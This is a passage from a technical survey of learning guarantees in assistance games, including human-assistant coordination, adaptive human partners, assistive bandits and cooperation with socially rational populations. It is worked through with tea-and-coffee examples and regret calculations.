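| Demonstration after a mistake (coffee-price example) | Objects to every loss above $\varepsilon$ and demonstrates without error | $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ surprises | $(S+1)\log(1/\varepsilon)$ surprises |

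## Proofs for a human and an assistant who learn together

Guarantees for a single learner treat the person as part of the environment. In a repeated assistance game, the person is learning too, and the way they signal their preference has to match how the assistant interprets it. In July 2026, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues published what they describe as the first provably efficient learning algorithms for this problem, which allow the preference to change every round. Over $T$ rounds, the pair's assistance regret grows as $T^{3/4}$, or as $\sqrt T$ if the two share some information before the game. Both rates measure regret against $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair earns.

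The number of possible policies is one obstacle. With $N$ preferences, $M_H$ human actions and $M_A$ assistant actions, there are $M_H^N M_A^{M_H}$ pairs of policies. That is 72 for three drinks and two signals, but about $3 \times 10^{20}$ for 20 drinks and five signals. The two players also have to coordinate without seeing each other's policies. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues first solve the problem for an imaginary planner who controls both players, and then work out how much worse the players do without one.

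### Readings as sets of pairs

The planner only has to choose a reading, because the person's best code follows from it. A reading can be written as a set of pairs, each containing a human action and the assistant's response. For example, "tea on one ring, coffee on two" becomes {(one, tea), (two, coffee)}. The drinks game has six possible pairs, and a reading may contain at most one pair for each signal, because the assistant cannot answer the same signal with two drinks. This is a partition constraint, meaning that the pairs are divided into groups and a set may contain only a limited number from each group.

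If the preference is $\theta$, the value of a set $S$ is the reward of its best pair:

$$V_\theta(S) = \max\big\{\, r(a_H, a_A; \theta) \,:\, (a_H, a_A) \in S \,\big\}.$$

The person selects that pair by choosing the signal. The problem resembles choosing where to open warehouses when each customer uses the best one available.

This value is submodular, which means that adding a pair to a set never increases the value by more than adding it to a subset would. A new pair helps only if it is better than the best pair already there, and the full set's best pair is at least as good as the subset's.

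Suppose that over 100 mornings the person wants tea 50 times, coffee 30 times and water 20 times. The set {(one, tea)} is worth 50, and adding (two, coffee) to it gains 30. Adding (two, coffee) to {(one, coffee)} gains nothing, because the person could already get coffee. Under the best reading, the assistant serves tea on one signal and coffee on the other, which is worth 80.

### From weights to a reading

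The planner uses a method from Si Salem, Özcan and colleagues (2023), in *Online Submodular Maximization via Online Convex Optimization*. Instead of choosing one drink for each signal, it gives every pair a weight between 0 and 1, and the weights for each signal add up to at most 1. On a morning when the person wants tea, the relaxed value is

$$\min\{1,\; y_{\text{one, tea}} + y_{\text{two, tea}}\}.$$

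The same approach works when the signal itself affects the reward. Suppose the right drink is worth 1 after one ring but only 0.8 after two, because ringing twice is a nuisance, and a wrong drink is worth 0. The relaxed value of a tea morning is then

$$0.2 \min\{1,\; y_{\text{one, tea}}\} + 0.8 \min\{1,\; y_{\text{one, tea}} + y_{\text{two, tea}}\}.$$

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that every assistance game has a relaxed value of this form. They sort the pairs by reward, then add up one capped sum for each drop in reward along the list.

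Capped sums are concave, so the planner can improve its weights with gradient methods. For 20 drinks and five signals, it needs only 100 weights, although there are 3.2 million readings.

The planner turns the weights into a reading by drawing a drink for each signal, using the weights as probabilities. This step can lose reward. Suppose both signals have a weight of 1/2 on tea and 1/2 on coffee. The relaxed value over the 100 mornings is 80, because the weights for each drink add up to 1. But the two draws give different drinks, which is worth 80, only half the time. A quarter of the time both signals mean tea, which is worth 50, and a quarter of the time both mean coffee, which is worth 30. The average is 60, or three quarters of the relaxed value.

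With $m$ signals, the worst case is a drink with weight $1/m$ on each. The probability that at least one signal leads to that drink is then $1-(1-1/m)^m$. This is 0.75 for two signals and about 0.67 for five, and it falls towards $1-1/e$ as $m$ grows.

The planner's regret bound follows in one line. Let $\tilde V_t$ be the relaxed value in round $t$, and let $\alpha$ be the fraction that the draw preserves on average. The relaxed value of an actual reading is never below its true value, so

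$$\alpha \max_S \sum_t V_t(S) - \mathbb{E}\sum_t V_t(S_t) \;\le\; \alpha\left[\max_y \sum_t \tilde V_t(y) - \sum_t \tilde V_t(y_t)\right].$$

The bracketed term is the ordinary regret of the gradient method. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues obtain the rate $M_H\sqrt{T \log M_A}$, which is about 210 for the drinks game over 10,000 mornings.

The proof depends on how the planner makes the draws. The rounding procedure in the paper's appendix draws a whole reading at once, so it could represent the half-and-half weights as an even chance of "tea on both signals" or "coffee on both". That is worth only 40 on average, which is half of 80 and below the promised 63%. Drawing separately for each signal fixes this.

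### What the approximation factor means

With a factor of $1-1/e$, the standard in the 100-morning example is about 51, and a pair that always has tea almost meets it. With the factor of 3/4 that applies to two signals, the standard is 60, and the same pair clearly misses it.

In a household this small, the planner can run multiplicative weights with one weight for each of the nine readings, which gives a guarantee against the full 80 without any approximation. Approximation becomes necessary when there are too many signals to list every reading. In general, no efficient algorithm can improve on $1-1/e$, under a standard assumption in complexity theory.

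The factor is a worst case, and planners may do much better. Si Salem and colleagues tested their method on five problems, including choosing influential people in a social network and forming teams. It always earned more than $1-1/e$ of an upper limit on the best fixed choice, and usually came close to that limit. But these tests had a single decision-maker, so they did not involve coordination.

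### Doing without the planner

The person can run the planner privately, because they know every past preference and what each pair of actions would have earned. A morning then goes as follows:

1. The person updates the planner with yesterday's preference and obtains a code and a reading.
2. They observe today's preference and ring as the code prescribes.
3. The assistant hears the ring and chooses a drink using its own learning algorithm.
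4. Both receive the reward, and the assistant learns from it.

The person acts as if the assistant already had the planner's reading, and never checks what the assistant actually brings. This prevents two problems. In the first, the person adopts the assistant's old reading just as the assistant adopts the person's old code, so they keep mismatching. In the second, the assistant ignores the bell, so the person stops using it to convey information, and they stay stuck there.

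To bound the pair's regret, let $h_t$ and $g_t$ be the planner's code and reading in round $t$, and let $\hat g_t$ be the assistant's actual reading. If OPT is the total reward of the best fixed pair, the pair's regret is

$$\Big[\alpha\,\text{OPT} - \sum_t r_t(h_t, g_t)\Big] + \Big[\sum_t r_t(h_t, g_t) - \sum_t r_t(h_t, \hat g_t)\Big].$$

The first bracket is the planner's regret. The second is the reward lost because the assistant doesn't have the planner's reading. Between two switches of the planner's policies, that reading stays the same. It is therefore one of the sequences that the assistant's tracking regret allows as a comparator. If the planner switches at most $S$ times with probability at least $1-\delta$, then

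$$R_T^{\text{assist},\alpha} \le R_T^{\alpha}(\text{planner}) + R_T^{\text{track}}(\text{assistant};\, S+1) + \delta T.$$

The last term covers the unlikely case in which the planner switches more often and the pair might lose everything. With $\delta = 1/T$, this term adds only 1.

Under the inequality, the person's side should be stable, so that there are few switches, and the assistant's side should adapt quickly after each switch. Any planner and any assistant can be used, including the planner that lists all nine readings.

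### The assistant's algorithm

The assistant keeps a separate copy of Fixed Share for each human action. After one ring, the "one ring" copy chooses the drink, and only that copy learns from the reward. The assistant sees only the reward of the drink it served, so each copy uses a bandit version of Fixed Share, which estimates the rewards of the other drinks. For 20 drinks and five signals, the assistant needs five copies with 20 probabilities each.

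Whenever the planner's reading stays the same, so does the right drink for every signal. Each copy therefore faces at most as many segments as the planner produces. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues add up the copies' regrets and obtain a tracking regret of order

$$M_H\sqrt{M_A T p \log(M_A T)}$$

for $p$ segments. The assistant needs to know its own actions and see its rewards, but it doesn't need a model of the person or a list of possible preferences.

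This sum is a loose bound because it counts all $T$ rounds for every copy, although only one copy acts in each round. If all copies use the same learning rate, their total regret is of order $\sqrt{M_H M_A T p \log(M_A T)}$, which is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{M_H}$.

### How often the planner should switch

A planner that updates its weights every morning could also change its reading each time, and the assistant would never catch up. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues make the planner change its weights less often, using an algorithm from *Improved Differentially Private and Lazy Online Convex Optimization* (Agarwal, Kale and colleagues, 2023). After each round, the algorithm computes a new probability distribution that favors weights that would have done well. It usually keeps the current weights, but the less likely they have become under the new distribution, the more likely it is to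 replace them with a fresh draw from it. The current weights are therefore always close to a random draw from the latest distribution, even though they change only occasionally.

The step from weights to a reading is also random, so the planner makes its random draws once, at the start, and reuses them. The same weights then always give the same reading. This leaves the average reward unchanged, but the effects of a lucky or unlucky draw persist. If the weights stayed at half tea and half coffee on both signals, one household in four would get tea every morning, whichever signal came. The guarantee is an average over such households.

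With a limit of $S$ switches, the regret bound of Agarwal and colleagues is of order $\sqrt T + T/S$, ignoring logarithms and the size of the game. *Lazy OCO* (2021) proves a matching lower bound of order $T/S$ for general convex losses, so a planner of this kind needs about $\sqrt T$ switches to reach a regret of $\sqrt T$. The assistant's tracking regret is then about

$$\sqrt{T \cdot \sqrt T} = T^{3/4},$$

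which is where the pair's rate comes from. Over 10,000 mornings, the planner loses about 100 per term but the assistant loses 1,000 in following it.

Fewer switches give a better balance. The planner's term $T/S$ equals the assistant's $\sqrt{TS}$ when $S = T^{1/3}$, and both are then $T^{2/3}$. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues don't choose this setting, but their inequality and the switching theorem both allow it. It improves the rate for a pair that shares nothing in advance from $T^{3/4}$ to $T^{2/3}$, up to logarithms. For 10,000 mornings, with all constants set to 1:

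| Switches $S$ | Planner, $\sqrt T + T/S$ | Assistant, $\sqrt{TS}$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,100 | 316 | 1,416 |
| 22 (about $T^{1/3}$) | 555 | 469 | 1,024 |
| 100 ($\sqrt T$) | 200 | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| 1,000 | 110 | 3,162 | 3,272 |

The advantage grows with the horizon. Over a million rounds, $T^{1/3}$ switches give a total of 21,000 and $\sqrt T$ switches give about 33,600.

The actual bounds are much larger than these figures. Under the proof's settings, the planner can switch up to $\sqrt{M_A M_H T}\log T$ times on average, or about 2,260 times in 10,000 mornings, so the person might change their code every four or five days. If the constant is 1, the full $T^{3/4}$ bound, including its logarithm, falls below the comparator's scaled-down reward in the drinks game only after nearly four billion mornings.

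### A shared codebook

Most of the assistant's regret comes from working out each new reading by trial and error. The person could instead use the bell to tell the assistant the new reading. To do this, the two must agree before the first round on a codebook that matches strings of signals to readings, and on a secret start string that marks the beginning of a message. The codebook only lists the possible readings, so the players still don't know which one will be best.

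Whenever the planner switches to a new reading, the person rings the start string and then the string for that reading. The assistant watches for the start string, decodes the string that follows, and uses the new reading until the next message.

The start string has $\lceil 2\log_{M_H} T\rceil$ signals, chosen at random. With two possible signals and 10,000 mornings, that is 27 mornings. The nine readings need another four, so each message takes 31 mornings, all counted as lost in the proof, during which the bell carries no information about what the person wants that day. A string this long makes false alarms unlikely. Any 27 ordinary rings have a 1 in 134 million chance of matching it, so the chance of a false alarm over the whole period is about 1 in 13,000.

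Each message adds regret that grows only logarithmically with $T$. With about $\sqrt T$ switches, the total regret is therefore of order $\sqrt T$ up to logarithmic factors, which is the best possible rate.

At realistic horizons the codebook may not help. With 100 switches in 10,000 mornings, the messages alone take 3,100 mornings, compared with a tracking regret of 1,000 for trial and error. With only 18 switches, the total is about 1,210, still above the 1,024 in the table. Over a million rounds the codebook does help, with a best total of about 14,300 compared with 21,000 without one.

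### If the person doesn't follow the algorithm

The theorems assume that the person runs the planner. Every morning, the person would have to sample from a distribution over the weights of all pairs and change their code when the sample requires it. A phone could do the calculation, but if it has the person's preference each morning, it could send that to the assistant instead.

Without this assumption, the assistant's half of the guarantee still has some value. Suppose the person always rings once for tea or coffee and twice for water. The assistant's best response to this code is to bring tea after one ring and water after two, which earns 70 in the 100-morning example. Its copies of Fixed Share learn this response from the rewards, with regret that grows at a rate of $\sqrt T$ because the code never changes. However long they play, the pair earns 10 less per 100 mornings than the best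 pair's 80, but more than the scaled-down standards of 51 and 60.

An assistant that relies on a model of the person may learn faster, but the model can be wrong. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) compares people who just pursue their objective with people who act to teach a robot that expects them to just pursue it. The paper proves that a robot that expects to be taught does worse with a person who isn't teaching than a robot that expects no teaching does with a teacher. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' assistant avoids both mistakes by making no assumption about why the person rang, but it must learn every signal from scratch.

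The planner also needs to know the reward that every pair of actions would have produced. A person who is still finding out what they like may know only how much they enjoyed the drink they got. For this kind of feedback, called bandit feedback, *Bandit Multi-linear DR-Submodular Maximization and Its Applications on Adversarial Submodular Bandits* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proves a regret bound of order $T^{2/3}\log T$ under a partition constraint, with the same factor of $1-1/e$. Ignoring the logarithm, that is about 464 over 10,000 mornings instead of 100. *Bandit Submodular Maximization under Matroid Constraints* (Wan and Zhang, 2026) extends the $T^{2/3}$ rate to a much wider class of constraints. According to Si Salem and colleagues, the 2023 paper had conjectured that sublinear regret was impossible for that class.

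### What the assistant sees

The tracking bound applies only if the assistant finds out each morning whether the drink was right. Coordination would be much easier if, after a wrong drink, the person also said which one they wanted. The assistant would then know every past preference, because a reward of 1 reveals the preference on the other mornings. If it also knows the reward function, it can run its own copy of the planner. If both copies use the same random numbers, they always produce the same output, so there is no tracking regret and the pair's regret is the planner's $\sqrt T$. The players still have to share the random numbers in advance, but they don't need to send any messages.

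### Preferences fixed in advance

The switching theorem of Agarwal and colleagues requires oblivious preferences for its regret bound. The codebook also requires them, because the start string is random only relative to preferences that were already fixed. If preferences could respond to the start string, ordinary rings might reproduce it and trigger false alarms. When preferences can react to earlier play, no pair of algorithms can guarantee sublinear regret in every assistance game.

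Even when preferences are oblivious, the comparator is a single pair of code and reading, so it does poorly if the person's habits change over the years. Suppose that for 5,000 mornings they want tea or coffee equally often, and for the next 5,000 they want coffee or water equally often. With the best fixed pair, the assistant serves coffee and one other drink, and earns 7,500. It would earn 10,000 if it served coffee and tea at first and replaced tea with water halfway through.

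Si Salem and colleagues prove a regret bound of order $\sqrt{P_T T}$ against choices that change over time, where $P_T$ is the path length of those choices. An assistance game would need a planner with both such a bound and few switches. The theorems of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues cover only the fixed pair.

### Open questions

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave open how regret must grow with the numbers of actions. Their $T^{3/4}$ bound contains the factor $M_H^{5/4}M_A^{3/4}$, which the shared learning rate described above reduces to $(M_H M_A)^{3/4}$. They also ask whether a pair can reach $\sqrt T$ without sharing anything before the game. Choosing $T^{1/3}$ switches brings the bound closer to $\sqrt T$ but doesn't reach it.

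Another question concerns assistants with private information. If only the assistant knows that the milk has run out, the person's best signal depends on something they can't see, and each has to inform the other.

They would also like to extend the results to long interactions under one preference. In their model, each preference lasts for one signal and one response, but a person cooking a meal with an assistant takes many actions towards the same goal and can use the early ones to show what they want. One could treat the whole interaction as a single round, but the number of possible human actions then grows exponentially with its length. Ten choices between two signals make 1,024 possible strings, which raises the factor $M_H^{5/4}$ from about 2.4 to about 5,800. *AssistanceZero* (2025) studies large assistance games empirically, in an environment with about $10^{400}$ possible goals,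 compared with around ten or fewer in the earlier small-scale studies it cites.

Persistent preferences could also make the assistant's task easier, but not if the code and reading are fixed. Suppose the person wants tea for the first 50 mornings, coffee for the next 30, and water for the last 20. An assistant that repeats the last successful drink, and tries the others when it fails, makes at most two mistakes in each stretch. It earns at least 94 without hearing the bell, while the best fixed code and reading still earn 80.

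## Proofs for a human whose behaviour adapts

The guarantees for a human and an assistant who learn together require the person to follow a planning algorithm. Real people change their behaviour because they get used to the assistant, find out what they like, or react to how it treated them earlier. Four papers prove guarantees for partners who adapt in these ways. Each restricts the partner differently, because no assistant can succeed with every possible partner. In all four, the reward function stays fixed while the person and the assistant interact. The assistant knows this function in two of the papers but not in the other two.

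### A partner who changes slowly

Suppose a person and an assistant each make either tea or toast every morning. Breakfast is worth 1 to both of them if they make one of each, and 0 if they make the same thing. The assistant knows these values, so no preference is hidden, but it doesn't know which the person will make tomorrow because the person is still getting used to having help.

Radanovic and colleagues study a more general version of this problem. The assistant and the person play $T$ episodes of $M$ rounds each. In each round, both act in the current state, and their actions determine the reward and influence the next state. Both fix a policy before each episode, and after it the assistant sees the person's policy, meaning the probability of each action in each state. The assistant's regret is how much less reward it earned than the best fixed policy would have earned with the same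 sequence of policies from the person.

The key assumption is that the person's policy changes by at most order $T^{-\alpha}$ between consecutive episodes, for some $\alpha > 0$. The size of a change is the sum of the absolute changes in action probabilities, in the state where this sum is largest. Switching from always making tea to always making toast is a change of 2. With $T = 10{,}000$ and a constant of 1, $\alpha = 0.5$ allows a change of 0.01 per morning, so a complete switch takes at least 200 mornings. With $\alpha = 1$ it would take at least 20,000, which is longer than the game. A person who makes the complete switch overnight violates the assumption, even if they do so only once and are otherwise stable.

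Like the restarts and sliding windows for a single learner, the algorithms favor recent episodes. In each state, the assistant scores every action by its reward and its effect on later rounds, then shifts probability towards actions that would have scored well. It counts the latest episode twice, as a forecast of the next. There are two ways to forget the past:

- **ExpRestart** discards everything after each block of $\Gamma$ episodes. This can make the assistant's own behaviour jump, and Radanovic and colleagues point out that a person might respond badly to that.
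- **ExpDRBias** works out what it would do using only the last episode, only the last two, and so on up to the last $\Gamma$, and plays the average of these policies. Yesterday's episode influences all of them and the oldest influences only one, so old information fades gradually.

Ignoring constants, the regret of ExpDRBias is at most $T\,\Gamma^{-3/4} + T^{1-\alpha}\,\Gamma$. Choosing $\Gamma$ involves the same trade-off as choosing the block length for Exp3. The two terms are equal when $\Gamma = T^{4\alpha/7}$, which gives

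$$R_T = O\!\left(T^{\max\{1 - 3\alpha/7,\; 1/4\}}\right).$$

For $T = 10{,}000$, with all constants set to 1:

| $\alpha$ | Largest change per episode | Window $\Gamma$ | Exponent | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 14 | 11/14, about 0.79 | 1,390 |
| 1 | 0.0001 | 193 | 4/7, about 0.57 | 193 |
| 1.75 | 0.0000001 | 10,000 | 1/4 | 10 |

The last rate is below $\sqrt T$, the best possible rate in many settings where the learner faces choices or rewards it can't predict. Here the assistant sees the person's actual probabilities, which barely change, so yesterday's policy is a good forecast of today's. However, the constants in the proof are so large that the bound for $\alpha = 1$ doesn't fall below $T$, the largest possible regret, until $T$ is in the billions, even if each new state depends only on the latest actions.

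Under the same assumptions, a simpler method has a better guarantee. The assistant knows the rewards and the person's last policy, so it can plan and play the best response to that policy. If the person's policy changes by at most $\rho$ between episodes, the value of any assistant policy changes by at most $C\rho$, where $C$ depends on how strongly the person influences later states. The planned response is therefore at most $2C\rho$ worse than the best response to the person's new policy. If $\rho$ is of order $T^{-\alpha}$, the total regret over $T$ episodes is of order $T^{1-\alpha}$, which is 100 for $\alpha = 0.5$ and $T = 10{,}000$, and a constant for $\alpha = 1$. This bound holds even against a comparator that changes every episode.

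ExpDRBias has the advantage of changing gradually. The best response, by contrast, can flip between toast and tea from one day to the next if the person makes tea on about half of all mornings. A person who adapts to the assistant may then start to change quickly too, which breaks the assumption that the person changes slowly. The theorem doesn't capture this advantage, because it assumes slow change whatever the assistant does.

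### Why sudden changes are hard to handle

If $\alpha = 0$, the person's policy can change by a fixed amount every episode, however long the game is. Radanovic and colleagues prove that, in this case, an efficient algorithm with sublinear regret would also solve a problem that computer scientists believe is intractable.

The problem is called agnostic parity learning. A learner sees strings of $n$ bits, each with a label that is supposed to indicate whether the number of ones in certain positions is odd or even. The learner doesn't know which positions count, and some labels are wrong. It has to predict labels nearly as well as the best choice of positions would. The best known algorithm for the offline version takes $2^{O(n/\log n)}$ time. Earlier work had turned the online version into the problem of finding a short path through a network that changes every round. Radanovic and colleagues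 turn this path problem into a collaboration in which the person's policy determines where each of the assistant's steps leads.

This result limits only what an assistant can compute, because the assistant has enough information to achieve low regret. With 20 states and four actions, there are $4^{20}$ deterministic policies, or about a trillion. An assistant with enough computing power could run multiplicative weights over all of them, and its regret against the best one would be at most 372 over 10,000 episodes, however abruptly the person changed.

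The hardness also depends on the person's influence over future states. The breakfast game has only one state and two actions, so multiplicative weights is easy to run and its regret is at most 59 over 10,000 mornings.

### From low regret to a good joint result

If the person decides between tea and toast by tossing a coin, every assistant policy earns about 5,000 over 10,000 mornings. The assistant therefore has almost no regret, even though a coordinated pair would earn 10,000. Radanovic and colleagues use a condition called smoothness to rule out such cases.

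Let $\eta(\pi_A, \pi_H)$ be the average reward when the assistant plays $\pi_A$ and the person plays $\pi_H$, and let $\eta^*$ be the highest possible value. The game is $(\lambda, \mu)$-smooth if there is an optimal pair $(\pi_A^*, \pi_H^*)$ such that, for all policies $\pi_A$ and $\pi_H$,

$$\eta(\pi_A^*, \pi_H) \ge \lambda\, \eta^* - \mu\, \eta(\pi_A, \pi_H).$$

This means the assistant's half of the optimal plan still has some value whatever the person does, unless the pair could do well in some other way.

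An assistant with regret $R_T$ earns at least as much as $\pi_A^*$ would have earned, minus $R_T$. Adding up the smoothness condition over all episodes and rearranging, the pair's average reward is at least

$$\frac{\lambda}{1+\mu}\,\eta^* - \frac{R_T}{(1+\mu)\,T}.$$

For episodes of finite length, the theorem subtracts a further term of order $1/M$.

Suppose breakfast consists of two separate jobs, each worth 1/2, and the assistant can do only one of them and the person only the other. The assistant's job is worth 1/2 even if the person does nothing, so $\lambda = 1/2$ and $\mu = 0$. The guarantee is half of the optimum, which is the most an assistant could promise when the person might not help at all.

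But the tea-and-toast game isn't smooth for any $\lambda > 0$. If the optimal plan has the assistant making toast and the person makes toast as well, the plan earns nothing. The drinks game isn't smooth either, because the best reading of the rings becomes worthless if the person swaps the meanings of one ring and two. The smoothness theorem therefore guarantees nothing in games where the main difficulty is coordination.

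### A person who is still learning what they like

In the assistive bandit, the preference is fixed but the reward is hidden from the assistant, which sees only what the person asks for.

Serving the most requested drink works well if the person already knows what they like, even if they often ask for the wrong thing. Chan and colleagues prove that total expected regret then stays below a fixed limit, however long the game lasts. If someone asks for tea 60% of the time and coffee 40%, with each request independent of the others, and tea is better by 0.3, the limit is about 15.

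With a greedy learner, however, this approach can leave the pair stuck on the wrong drink, as in the stale coffee example. Suppose a person knows that tea is worth 0.5 to them but has never tried coffee. Each cup of coffee is worth 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise. They try coffee on the first morning and then always ask for whichever drink has the higher average so far. In one household in five, the first coffee is bad and the person asks for tea from then on. An assistant that serves the most requested drink, with ties going to the latest request, then serves tea forever and loses 0.3 per morning on average. Averaged over all households, the total loss is at least 600 over 10,000 mornings.

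A guarantee is possible if the person asks most often for the drink with the best average so far, even if some of their requests are random. Chan and colleagues' assistant tries every drink on a fixed schedule that becomes sparser over time, and otherwise serves the most requested drink. For example, it could try the drinks in turn on mornings 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, which uses only 100 of 10,000 mornings. The person's averages then approach the true values, the best drink becomes their most frequent request, and the assistant's regret per round tends to zero. The theorem doesn't give a rate for this convergence. It also requires the preference to stay the same, because a count of all past requests adjusts to a change as slowly as multiplicative weights does.

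### Why a poor learner can be a good partner

A win-stay-lose-shift learner asks for the same drink again if it was good, and for a different one at random if it was bad. Suppose tea is good 90% of the time and coffee 50%. Without an assistant, this person switches away from tea after 10% of cups and from coffee after 50%, so they drink tea on five mornings out of six on average. Over 10,000 mornings, they get about 667 fewer good drinks than if they always chose tea, and this loss grows in proportion to the number of mornings $T$.

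This behaviour is ideal with an assistant because each request reveals whether the previous drink was good. If the assistant served tea, a request for more tea means it was good, and a request for coffee means it was bad. The assistant therefore knows every reward and can choose drinks using any bandit algorithm, even if the person asked for a different drink. Chan and colleagues prove that the pair's regret can grow only logarithmically, matching the best possible regret for a learner that sees the rewards itself.

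The same argument works when preferences drift. A win-stay-lose-shift request depends only on the latest drink, so it still reveals the latest reward. The assistant could therefore use the restarts and sliding windows designed for learners that observe their rewards. But this works only if the person is known to behave this way and accepts an assistant that treats their requests as feedback on the last drink.

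More generally, Chan and colleagues show that if the assistant picks a wrong option with probability at most $f$, the person's requests must contain at least $(1-f)\log_2 N - 1$ bits of information about which of the $N$ options is best. For 20 options and an error rate of 5%, this is about 3.1 bits. For two options the formula is never positive, so it imposes no requirement.

### Simulations of assisted learners

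Chan and colleagues tested these ideas with four options and 50 rounds. Each option was good with a fixed probability, drawn at random before the first round. They trained a neural network to assist one type of simulated person, then measured how it performed with that type and with others, averaging over 100,000 runs.

The simulated people used five learning methods. 90% of the time, an $\varepsilon$-greedy learner asks for the option that has been best so far, and otherwise it asks for a random one. A learner using Thompson sampling asks for each option with the probability that it is the best. One using upper credible limit, which researchers have used to model human behaviour in bandit tasks, favours options whose value is uncertain. The Gittins index is the best policy when later rewards count for less. The fifth method was win-stay-lose-shift.

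The table gives the change in total reward compared with no assistance:

| Simulated person | Assistant has the right model | Assistant assumes $\varepsilon$-greedy | Assistant assumes the person already knows what they like |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\varepsilon$-greedy | +2.13 | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | +3.75 | +0.94 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling | +0.60 | +0.33 | −0.19 |
| Upper credible limit | +2.43 | +1.76 | +1.28 |
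| Gittins index | −0.71 | −1.09 | −1.50 |

With the right model, assistance reduced the regret of the win-stay-lose-shift learner from about 7.3 to 3.5. The best unassisted learner, the Gittins index, had a regret of 3.2. Assistance made the Gittins learner slightly worse, which Chan and colleagues attribute to imperfect training.

An assistant that assumed the person already knew what they liked did harm in four cases out of five. For three of the five learners, watching five requests also led it to give the true values of the options a lower probability density than it would have without watching. Assuming the wrong kind of learner was usually less harmful, but an assistant trained for the Gittins index reduced the reward of every type of learner except upper credible limit.

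People whose early requests revealed more about the best option had lower regret when assisted, with a correlation of −0.82. In another version, the assistant chose each round whether to act or let the person act. It learned to try all the options first so the person could form an opinion, then watch what they chose, and finally stick with the best option. Chan and colleagues list their simple models of human learning as a significant limitation.

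### Partners who share a convention

A new assistant may join a community whose members already cooperate well with each other. Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok (2024), in *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate with Populations of Socially Rational Agents*, ask how much it must observe before it can cooperate too. In their model, two players repeat a game for $T$ rounds, and each has a private type that determines their rewards. The assistant first studies recordings of community members playing with each other, which include each player's type. It then plays with a new partner whose type it can't see.

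The paper calls a population socially rational, or "socially intelligent", if its members satisfy two conditions:

- **Consistency:** each member has low external regret, with high probability, whoever they play with.
- **Compatibility:** when any two members play together, both do nearly as well as in some Pareto-optimal equilibrium. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating alone, and it is Pareto-optimal here if no other equilibrium is better for both.

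Consistency alone isn't enough for good cooperation, since even the pair that ignored the bell and always had tea had no external regret.

Loftin and colleagues measure the assistant's success by its altruistic regret, which counts only the partner's reward:

$$R_T^{\text{alt}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big( v(\theta) - u(a_t; \theta) \big).$$

Here $\theta$ is the partner's type, $u(a_t;\theta)$ is the partner's reward in round $t$, and $v(\theta)$ is the reward the partner would get in the Pareto-optimal equilibrium that is worst for them. If both players share a reward, as in an assistance game, altruistic regret is the regret against the best joint action. If they don't, the assistant can have low altruistic regret by letting the partner exploit it. In the paper's version of the prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium is for both players to defect, which gives each a reward of 1. If the assistant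 always cooperates with a defector, the partner gets 3 and the assistant gets 0, so the assistant's altruistic regret is −2 per round.

### How many recordings the assistant needs

If the community is consistent but not compatible, even unlimited recordings may not be enough. Its members may have settled on poor outcomes with each other, in which case the recordings contain no example of good cooperation. A new partner also has no reason to reveal their type.

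If the community is compatible but not consistent, its members might begin with a secret handshake, in which each player signals their type through their first $k$ actions. They may refuse to cooperate ever again with anyone who gets it wrong. With $N$ actions per player, there are $N^{2k}$ possible exchanges. After seeing $M$ different ones, an assistant that guesses in unfamiliar cases fails with probability

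$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{N^k}\right)\left(1 - \frac{M}{N^{2k}}\right).$$

A five-round handshake with two actions has 1,024 possible exchanges, and the assistant has to see 919 of them to keep the failure rate below 10%. If all exchanges are equally likely, this takes about 2,300 recordings. The number required grows as $N^{2k}$, which matches the theorem. The proof ends with $N^{3k}$, but this is an algebraic error, since only $N^{2k}$ exchanges are possible.

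For a community that satisfies both conditions, Loftin and colleagues claim that failing the handshake can lead to an altruistic regret of $T$, the maximum possible. But they calculate this regret using the type that the assistant wrongly assumed, not the partner's actual type. An assistant that failed the handshake could choose its actions at random and would then play its part of any equilibrium at least a fraction $1/N$ of the time, so a consistent partner would earn at least about $v(\theta)/N$ per round. With four actions, the loss is at most about three quarters of the maximum. A loss proportional to $T$ may still be unavoidable, but the proof doesn't establish this.

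The upper bound uses a strategy called imitate-then-commit:

1. For the first $\tilde T$ rounds, the assistant copies what community members did in the recordings.
2. It notes how often each pair of actions occurred in those rounds.
3. It picks one of the partner's actions at random, according to how often the partner took it, and looks at how it played itself in the rounds with that action.
4. It plays that way for the rest of the game.

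For example, if both players chose A in half of the opening rounds and B in the rest, the assistant commits to A or B with equal probability. A consistent partner learns to respond well to a fixed strategy, so the assistant only has to imitate the opening rounds for the pair to earn nearly as much as they did then.

With $K$ recordings, altruistic regret per round is at most $2\delta + 3\varepsilon + \delta_K$. The first two terms come from the community's own imperfections, and

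$$\delta_K = \frac{N^{2(\tilde T+1)}\,|\Theta|\,\tilde T^2 \log K}{K}$$

is the error in imitation, where $|\Theta|$ is the number of types. The number of recordings grows exponentially with the length of the opening instead of the whole game. But the opening can't be too short, because the partner has to be doing well on average by the end of it. If a five-round handshake earns nothing, the opening must last 50 rounds for the average loss to fall to 0.1. With two actions and three types, the bound then requires about $3 \times 10^{37}$ recordings to bring $\delta_K$ down to 0.1. The true number could be far lower, because members who have completed the handshake may simply repeat the same actions, so most of the possible histories never occur.

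### A partner who reacts to recent events

Suppose in the breakfast game the person always does whatever job the assistant did the day before. An assistant that always makes toast soon gets no reward, because the person makes toast too. An assistant that does the job the person didn't do the day before succeeds only every other day. But if the assistant switches jobs every day, breakfast is right every morning.

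Repeated policy regret can recognise this solution. A strategy, for either player, assigns probabilities to actions after every possible history. Let $U_t$ be the expected reward in round $t$ when the assistant's strategies are $\sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_t$ and the person's are $\tau_1, \dots, \tau_t$. Then

$$R_T^{\text{rep}} = \max_{\hat\sigma \in \mathcal{C}_T} \sum_{t=1}^T U_t(\hat\sigma_{1:t}, \tau_{1:t}) - \sum_{t=1}^T U_t(\sigma_{1:t}, \tau_{1:t}).$$

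As with policy regret, the person's way of reacting stays the same. But the comparator may also use the history, so "do the opposite of yesterday" counts as a single fixed strategy.

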